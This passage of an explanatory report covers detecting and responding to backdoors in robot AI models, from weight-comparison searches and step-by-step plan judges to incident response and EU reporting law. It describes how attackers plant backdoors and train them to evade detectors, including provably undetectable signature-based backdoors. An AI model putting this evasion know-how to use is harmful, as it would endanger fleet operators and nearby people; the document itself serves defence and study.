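False alarms matter more for a monitor that checks every input than for a scanner that checks a model once. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), such a monitor wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of harmless prompts when tested on clean models. If each warehouse robot received five instructions an hour, the fleet would have at least 1,000 false alarms a day. The company could raise the threshold, but the monitor would then miss more real triggers.

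### Comparing new weights with a trusted parent

The company may have a trusted older copy of the model, perhaps because a lineage record identifies the new model's parent. Subtracting the parent's weights from the new ones leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, the changes may have an unusually strong effect on how the model processes that word.

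Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, turned this idea into a search that never runs the suspect model. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on it. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because any two models fine-tuned from the same parent give similar rankings. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in several clean models fine-tuned from that parent. In one test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the search ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

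The search found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors and flagged none of six clean models. But all these models had fewer than half a billion weights, whereas OpenVLA has 7 billion. Khilar also cites earlier work in which another weight-based detector was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. Reese and colleagues likewise found that weight analysis in TrojAI was fast but worked best on small models.

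An attacker who knew about Khilar's search could defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, and the search failed on all of them, while the backdoors worked as well as before. One backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the search examines was restored to its original value. The search can therefore give a clue to the trigger, but it can't be used to remove the backdoor.

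The comparison can't find a backdoor that was already in the parent model, because the subtraction cancels whatever both models share. A robot company that fine-tuned a published model that already contained an INFUSE backdoor might therefore get a clean result. To search for that backdoor, the company would need an earlier model from before the backdoor was planted.

### How far the results apply to robots

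The best TrojAI detectors scored perfectly on one set of language models in which every backdoor worked at least 95% of the time. Testers then ran four of these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the results were close to random guessing. Detectors for an earlier question-answering task lost much less accuracy on unreliable backdoors. An attacker with 400 robots to choose from may not need a reliable backdoor. If the fleet meets the crate twice a day, a backdoor that works one time in three will still act about every other day.

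Reese and colleagues did not test models with more than 7 billion weights, and they say a detector for one kind of AI often fails on another. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from a single team, so a company that can run several searches should choose methods that detect different signs.

There is less evidence for robot models. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report backdoors that evaded every defence they tried on a vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights. They also report that some behaviour-based detectors caught the backdoors on a smaller model.

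A clean result on update 4.3 would make a simple backdoor somewhat less likely, but it would not justify removing any of the robots' other safeguards.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Some failures to find backdoors may be unavoidable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that certain backdoors cannot be found in any practical amount of time if some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

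A backdoor based on digital signatures can be added to any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check that reads small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. If those details contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. With the secret signing key, the attacker can make a tiny change to any input so that it passes the check. An engineer who can only try inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

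An engineer with the weights might still notice the hidden check. Another construction prevents this, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that only for two simple kinds of model. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the training starts from. Even with all the weights and training data, an engineer would have to solve one of the hard problems to tell the resulting model from a clean one. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to a kind of pretrained image model that many robots use to process camera images.

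The theorem doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has put one of these in a robot. The version with a signature would probably be hard to trigger with an object in front of a camera, because lighting and sensor noise would change the last digits of the pixel values. An attacker who could send the robot altered image files would not have that problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the risk without finding the backdoor:

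- The buyer can require proof that the training followed the agreed steps with honest random numbers. Producing this proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it is much harder to arrange if the supplier also designs the training.
- The buyer can continue training the model. This may not help, because the backdoor with a signature can survive it.
- The robot can add random noise to each input, which may destroy a trigger made of tiny changes. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large the changes are, and the attacker doesn't know what noise to expect. Noise would do little against a blue mug on the table.

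Many attackers plant a backdoor by adding training examples, labelled so that the model learns a rule for recognising triggers, instead of writing the backdoor directly into the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule, because the model also had to learn it from examples. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

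Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both worked when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both failed when it was hard. But a company searching for an unknown backdoor has no labelled triggers. Kaneko's result is more useful after an incident, once the company has recordings of scenes that triggered the robot's hidden behaviour. It doesn't apply to backdoors written directly into the weights.

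### Checking each step of a plan

A robot can also refuse a dangerous action without anyone knowing what caused it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a second language model to judge a household robot's plans. Some of the team also worked on MuTRAP.

PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. It then gives the judge one planned action at a time, along with the earlier actions and the current state of each object. If the judge labels the action harmful, the robot stops. Otherwise PROTEA updates the description and moves to the next action. The earlier actions matter because, as Popular Science explains, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medication in it a few steps before.

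Altaweel and colleagues made test plans by adding harmful actions to ordinary household tasks. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They tested six language models as judges, all from 2024 or 2025. The table compares PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once, for the three models best at finding harmful plans.

| Judge | Whole plan: harmful plans caught | Whole plan: alarms that were correct | PROTEA: harmful plans caught | PROTEA: alarms that were correct |
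|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these judges, checking each step caught no more harmful plans overall and caused many more false alarms. The judges sometimes flagged the robot merely for walking towards a bin, or classed throwing away clean towels as malicious. PROTEA helped weaker judges. Phi-4, for example, caught only 50.7% of harmful plans when given the whole plan, and clearly more when it checked each step. All the judges did worst on plans to throw away valuable things such as keys, probably because taking out the rubbish is a normal task.

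One of the researchers told Popular Science that PROTEA was "reasonably accurate". That seems fair for the test, but a much larger share of its alarms would be false in real use, where almost every plan is harmless. Altaweel and colleagues also showed that a real robot arm could carry out a harmful plan, in this case throwing away a container of medicine. They did not measure PROTEA's accuracy on a working robot in that demonstration.

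A good judge would probably catch the harmful MuTRAP plan, but it would miss a backdoor in a vision-language-action model that produces movements directly, because there is no written plan to check. It could also approve a harmful plan if the description of the room left out a person. The company should choose a judge from a different source and update it separately, because otherwise the same backdoor might affect both models.

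Fixed rules are an alternative to a second model's judgement. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn safety rules into formal logic for the current scene and then automatically checks the robot's plan against them. Such rules make clear why the robot refused an action. But somebody has to write them, and Altaweel and colleagues point out that they usually don't transfer well to new settings.

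### Limits on speed, force and location

The simplest safeguards limit the robot's movements regardless of its plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* mentions a filter for mobile robots that turns written safety instructions into limits on position and movement. If the planned path would break a limit, the filter replaces that path with the closest one that keeps a safe distance.

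For strong protection, the limits should run on a separate controller that has its own sensors and can stop the motors. If they are part of the main software, a bad update can change them, and an intruder who controls the main computer can switch them off, as Laflamme warned about collision detection on the Unitree G1. Updates to the controller should need a different signing key or someone physically present at the robot.

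The limits work best together. If a robot slows by 2 metres per second every second, its braking distance in metres is its speed squared, divided by 4. It needs 36 centimetres to stop from 1.2 metres per second, but 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. A controller that brakes when somebody is half a metre away can therefore prevent a collision only if it also limits the speed.

| Limit | What it could stop | What it would not stop |
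|---|---|---|
| Top speed | A backdoor that makes the robot race down an aisle | A slow collision with a shelf |
| Force of the arm and gripper | Crushing somebody's hand | A cut from a sharp knife, which needs little force |
| Permitted zones | Driving into an area reserved for people | Harmful actions inside the permitted area |
| Distance to people | Driving into somebody the sensors can detect | Dropping a box from a high shelf |

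Zone limits also depend on locating the robot correctly. If the controller uses the same map as the main computer, an update that damages the map can shift the boundary. Floor markers that the controller reads itself would avoid this.

Even with these limits, a backdoor could make robots stop. One robot standing still is usually safe, but 40 could block an exit or halt deliveries in a hospital. Cutting the power can also be dangerous if the robot needs it to hold a load or stay upright. Popular Science reports that Neura Robotics is designing humanoids to collapse on themselves if a joint breaks and they lose their balance, because this is safer for people nearby than a wild fall.

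## Tracing a changed behaviour to its cause and restoring the fleet

The engineers know how the unexplained module got into update 4.2, but not whether it caused the rise from 2 to 3 protective stops per 100 hours. This section explains how they could have found out, starting from the morning of the first alarm, when 380 robots were running 4.2 and 20 were still on 4.1. The company has to make the robots safe, save the evidence, find the cause and restore the fleet, in roughly that order. If the cause might be an attack, the robots' manufacturer may also have to warn the authorities within 24 hours, before the investigation is finished.

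No robot company seems to have published an account of tracing a changed behaviour to a corrupted update and restoring its fleet, so the procedure below relies mostly on ordinary practice for computers, adapted for machines that move.

### Making the robots safe and saving evidence

The company should first stop sending 4.2 to more robots. Robots that already have it could keep working at a lower top speed if the fault is only a nuisance, such as one extra stop every 100 hours. If a robot has driven towards somebody, or the engineers suspect an intruder, the affected robots should put down their loads and park. Staff can then disconnect them from the network so that an intruder can't send commands or erase the logs.

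Staff should leave the robots' computers switched on at first. Turning a computer off or restarting it clears its working memory, which may hold the only copy of an intruder's program. Reinstalling the software also overwrites the disk. The nightly map update destroys evidence too, so the engineers should suspend it.

They then make copies, starting with whatever would disappear soonest:

1. The contents of working memory, with a list of running programs and network connections.
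2. The whole disk, including software, settings, weights, logs and stored state.
3. Records on other computers, such as the download server, the cloud service and the publisher's build system.

The engineers compute a digest of each copy and keep the digests on a separate computer, so they can later show that nobody altered the evidence. They examine the copies and leave the originals alone. They should note how far off each robot's clock is, because a wrong clock could make the extra stops seem to begin before the update.

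Copying every disk in full may be impractical. If each disk holds 500 gigabytes and the connection carries 100 megabytes per second, one copy takes about 83 minutes, and 400 copies fill 200 terabytes. The company could copy perhaps ten disks in full, including a few from robots that behave normally, and collect only logs, stored state and file digests from the rest. It should also leave one affected robot untouched in case someone thinks of another test later.

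An attacker may already have deleted the logs, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM. Robots should therefore send their logs every day to a computer where their credentials let them add records but not delete any.

### Comparing installed files with approved ones

The engineers next compute the digests of the files on the copied disks and compare them with the signed manifest for 4.2. They do this on a separate computer, because a compromised robot could report false digests.

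| Result | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The digest matches | The robot has the approved file, which may still be faulty |
| The digest differs | Tampering, a damaged disk or an unfinished installation |
| The file is on the robot but not in the manifest | Stored state, a local settings file, or something that a module or an intruder left behind |
| The file is in the manifest but not on the robot | A failed installation, or somebody deleted it |

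In the invented fleet, every program file matches, including the module, because the publisher signed it with everything else. The engineers can therefore set aside tampering with the program files on these robots and investigate 4.2 itself, stored state, hardware and surroundings. If only some robots had changed, they could also look for a file that all the changed robots have and the others lack.

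### The swap test

The 20 robots still on 4.1 allow a quick first check. If they work in the same warehouses and their rate has also risen to 3, the cause is probably in the surroundings, such as extra staff or a newly polished floor.

If their rate is still 2, the engineers put 4.1 back on 20 affected robots and install 4.2 on the 20 unaffected ones. The other 360 stay on 4.2 for comparison. If the engineers think 4.2 might be dangerous, they should run the test in a closed-off area.

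| Affected robots, after going back to 4.1 | Unaffected robots, after getting 4.2 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to 2 | Rise to 3 | The update |
| Stay at 3 | Stay at 2 | The affected robots' hardware, such as worn sensors, or the place where they work |
| Fall to 2 | Stay at 2 | The update combined with something about the affected robots, such as worn sensors that only the new driver reads badly |
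| Stay at 3 | Rise to 3 | A change that the update made and a rollback doesn't undo, such as an altered map |

Reinstalling software can improve a robot's behaviour whatever the version, because the robot restarts and the technician may wipe its camera. To check for this, the engineers can reinstall 4.2 on another 20 affected robots. If their rate falls too, the version isn't the reason for the improvement.

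The engineers should choose at random from the affected robots rather than pick the worst ones. Robots with a true rate of 3 stops per 100 hours average 2.1 stops in a 70-hour week, but about 24 of the 380 will have five or more by chance. Those 24 will probably average about two the next week without any repair, so whatever the engineers installed on them will seem to have worked.

Testing one robot of each kind is too slow if the engineers rely on stop counts. A single robot would need 143 working days to run the 1,430 hours required, whereas 20 robots would need about a week. If the engineers suspect late braking, they can measure stopping distances and have an answer after a few runs.

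### Eight combinations of code, weights and stored state

Suppose the swap test points to the update, and version 4.2 brought new weights as well as new code. The robots' stored state has also changed since they installed it. Code (including settings and written instructions), weights and stored state can each be old or new, which gives eight combinations.

The last three columns of the table give the stops per 100 hours that the engineers would expect under three different explanations.

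| Code | Weights | Stored state | New code is the cause | New stored state is the cause | New code and new weights cause it together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New | Old | Old | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Old | New | Old | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Old | Old | New | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| New | New | Old | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| New | Old | New | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Old | New | New | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| New | New | New | 3 | 3 | 3 |

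The all-old and all-new combinations check the test itself. If they don't give 2 and 3 respectively, the engineers have left out something that affects the result, perhaps the boot firmware.

The number of bad combinations helps show which kind of fault it is. If one part causes the fault alone, four of the eight combinations are bad. If the fault needs two parts together, two are bad, and if it needs all three, only the all-new combination is bad. If either of two parts is enough to cause the fault, six are bad.

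An engineer who added each new part to the old version separately would miss a fault that appears only when two new parts run together. For example, the new weights might produce commands for sharper turns, and the new code might remove a limit that used to soften them, though either change would look harmless alone.

Mixing versions can also create faults that neither version has, such as when one component sends an angle in degrees and another reads it as radians. The engineers would then learn nothing about the extra stops. They should first check that the formats agree and test every combination in simulation. A small conversion program may help where the formats differ.

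The old stored state has to come from a backup made before 4.2. Calibration values have to come from the same robot, because no two cameras or arms are exactly alike. The engineers also need to reload the chosen state before each day's runs and keep the nightly map update off. Otherwise the new code would gradually alter the old map, and after a few nights they would be testing a different combination without realising it.

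Counting stops for 1,430 hours in each combination would take 11,440 hours, or 57 days on 20 robots. Measuring braking instead would take only 40 runs, five in each combination.

### Finding one component among 32

If the combinations point to the code, the engineers still have to find which part is responsible. Suppose 4.2 changed 32 components. The engineers build a version with 16 of the new components and the old versions of the other 16. If the rate is 3, the cause is among the 16 new ones, and if it is 2, the cause is among the components they left old. They split the group containing the cause in half and repeat the test with 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 of the new components. Five tests are enough if only one component is responsible, because 2⁵ = 32.

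Five tests of about 1,430 robot-hours each take 7,150 robot-hours in total. Twenty robots, running 200 hours a day between them, would need 36 days. The whole fleet of 400 would need less than two days, but every robot would then be driving among people with an experimental mixture of software.

The tests can also run at the same time. The engineers number the components from 0 to 31 and write each number as five binary digits. They set up five groups of 20 robots. The first group gets the new version of every component whose first digit is 1, the second group gets the new version of those whose second digit is 1, and so on. If component 19 is responsible, the rate rises in the first, fourth and fifth groups, because 19 is 10011 in binary. The search uses the same number of robot-hours but, with 100 robots, takes only about a week.

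Both methods are less reliable than they seem. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, a single test is right about 87.5% of the time on average, so all five tests are right only about half the time (0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51). For a 95% chance of finding the right component, each test has to be right about 99% of the time, which takes roughly 5,400 hours per test. Twenty robots would then need more than four months to finish the search.

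The engineers should therefore start with recordings. They can replay raw sensor data through 32 versions of the software, each with one new component, on ordinary computers in perhaps a few hours. If the fault appears in the robot's commands, the results will contain little noise. They then need working robots only to confirm the answer. Adding the suspect component to 4.1 should raise the rate to 3, and removing it from 4.2 should lower the rate to 2.

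If the engineers can't find the fault in the recordings, they should test the most likely cause first. If the new sensor driver has a 50% chance of being responsible, testing it alone before repeatedly halving the remaining candidates reduces the expected number of tests from 5 to about 3.5.

Halving fails if two components cause the fault only in combination and end up in different halves. An engineer who tests one half and finds nothing will blame the other half, and finally an innocent component. Testing both halves exposes the problem, because neither causes the fault. The engineer can then keep the second half new while halving the first, and afterwards do the reverse, which takes about ten tests in all. Andreas Zeller published an automatic version of this search in 1999, in a paper with the apt title *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*

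### Locking out the attacker and reinstalling

If somebody tampered with the update, the company has to lock the attacker out before it repairs anything. Otherwise, a repaired robot that still accepts updates signed with a stolen key could receive the same bad software again. The publisher replaces any signing key the attacker may have used, and the company replaces the robots' credentials and its cloud passwords. The company then tracks which robots still accept an old key, including those in storage or at the repair shop, until none are left.

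Robots that an intruder may have controlled could send false reports about their software, so a technician should reinstall it by cable, from a copy that engineers have kept offline and whose origin they have checked.

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't replace the boot firmware or the firmware in the motor controllers. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018, SP 800-193) describe how a computer can protect its firmware against unauthorised changes, detect them and recover from them. According to *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary by the firmware vendor AMI, the computer should check its firmware and critical data for unauthorised changes before running the firmware.

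AMI also explains the three levels in the guidelines:

- A protected computer resists unauthorised changes but may be unable to repair its firmware fully if one gets through.
- A recoverable computer can detect corrupted firmware or data and restore them.
- A resilient computer meets all the requirements for protection, detection and recovery.

If a fleet's robots are protected but not recoverable, and a technician needs half an hour to reprogram each one by hand, 400 robots take 200 hours of work. A computer meets a level only if all its critical devices do, so a robot with a recoverable main computer and unprotected joint controllers shouldn't count as recoverable. Firmware recovery won't help if the approved firmware caused the problem, because the robot will restore the same fault.

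Replay protection will block a return to 4.1, and switching it off would let an attacker install old versions too. The publisher usually solves this by re-signing the 4.1 files with a version number higher than 4.2, after adding any security fixes introduced in 4.2. The engineers also need to check that 4.1 can read the robots' current files, because 4.2 may have converted the maps to a new format.

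### Restoring stored state and weights

A backup restores a robot's map immediately, but the map will lack any changes made since, such as a shelf that staff have moved. Building a new map takes longer but needs no backup. Memory files are short enough for someone to compare line by line with an old copy, keeping the new notes that staff recognise as true. Measuring calibration values again is usually safest.

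The backup must be older than the corrupted update, which may have been installed long before anyone noticed a problem. In Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, Sylvie Mbayin of the machinery supplier Danfoss Power Solutions describes a hypothetical attacker who alters a farm machine's calibration data so slightly that the only symptom is a harvest 20% below expectation. A farmer who kept each backup for only a month would have no clean one left by harvest. If nobody knows when an intruder got in, as at the ROS build farm, no backup is certain to be clean, and it is better to rebuild the stored state.

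The company should go back to older weights it trusts rather than try to repair the suspect ones with further training, because a backdoor like INFUSE mostly survives it. If the parent model is also suspect, the company has to find another parent and repeat its own fine-tuning. This is much easier if it has kept its recordings and training code.

### Returning to service

The restored robots should go back to work in stages, as with any other update, but the company needs a stricter test. When watching for harm, it assumed a rate of 2 stops per 100 hours and raised the alarm at 38 or more stops in 1,430 hours. If it used the same limit to judge the repair, a fleet still making 3 stops per 100 hours would pass about 20% of the time.

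The company should now assume that the fault remains until a trial has few enough stops to suggest otherwise. If the most it allows for a pass is 32 stops, robots still at a rate of 3 will pass only about 5% of the time. Robots back at a rate of 2 will pass about three times in four, and those that don't will need a longer trial.

### Reports and records that the law requires

In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act sets the most urgent deadline. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer has to send:

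- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report, which is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

According to TechTarget, manufacturers must report severe incidents, which include the introduction of malicious code into a product, but not routine bugs. The manufacturer would therefore have to report the module in 4.2 if an attacker planted it, but probably not if it was a testing tool that the driver's supplier left in by accident. The manufacturer is unlikely to know on the first day which of these happened. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* suggests considering a voluntary report in such cases. In its guidance, the Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications as they learn more.

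Addleshaw Goddard points out that the reporting duty also covers products sold before the act and products the manufacturer no longer supports. Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The manufacturer must report, but the warehouse company will often notice a problem first, so its contract should name somebody at the manufacturer whom staff can reach at any hour.

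The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to produce some of the evidence that engineers need after an alarm. A machine must:

- protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption
- identify the software it needs to operate safely, and make this information easy to get at any time
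- collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration
- log interventions and the versions of safety software that anyone installs after the sale, and keep each record for five years

Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as those that keep learning in use, must also record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The European Union forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including those the machine makes itself while learning. A map drift of 4.5 centimetres might break this rule if the robot relies on the map to keep away from people.

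The required logs won't always be enough to trace a changed behaviour to its cause. The five-year log covers safety software, so new weights for choosing routes might not appear in it, although the machine should still collect evidence that its software changed. The five-year log and the decision records are also kept only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so a company that wants to use them for its own investigations should secure access in the purchase contract.

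Manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to delay the rules on corruption and logging until 11 December 2027. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports their claim that compliance costs over a million euros per platform architecture. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that the hazards of remote access were not new, and that companies that had done nothing so far would not use the extra time.

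In April 2026, the European Commission expected no delay, according to its draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In November, Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* still gave the January date. The associations' complaint about timing is reasonable, though, because the technical standard for these rules, EN 50742, was due in October 2026, which would leave manufacturers about three months to apply it.

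Further rules for machines with AI will follow. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a law of July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since 22 January 2021, requires a manufacturer to have an audited system for managing software updates before it can get a type of road vehicle approved. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the manufacturer must keep proof of the software version on each type of vehicle and know whether an update affects the approval. The warehouse company needs a more detailed record, because tracing a fault depends on knowing what software each robot was running.

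Which of these laws applies depends on the kind of robot:

| Robot | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot, industrial arm or humanoid at work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot vacuum for the home | Yes | No, as a household appliance | No |
| Robot mower | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car or lorry | No | No | Yes, if it can receive software updates |

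UN Regulation 156 also covers trailers and farm tractors that can receive updates. The Machinery Regulation leaves out machines specially designed for military or police use, and those for temporary research use in laboratories. The Machinery Regulation's new requirements apply only to machines that first come onto the market on or after the start date, as Heute's *Mähroboter* explains for robot mowers. The 400 robots already at work would not need the new logs, but any the company bought from a later batch would. The company should keep its own record of every installation on every robot, or it will be able to trace a fault in only part of its fleet.
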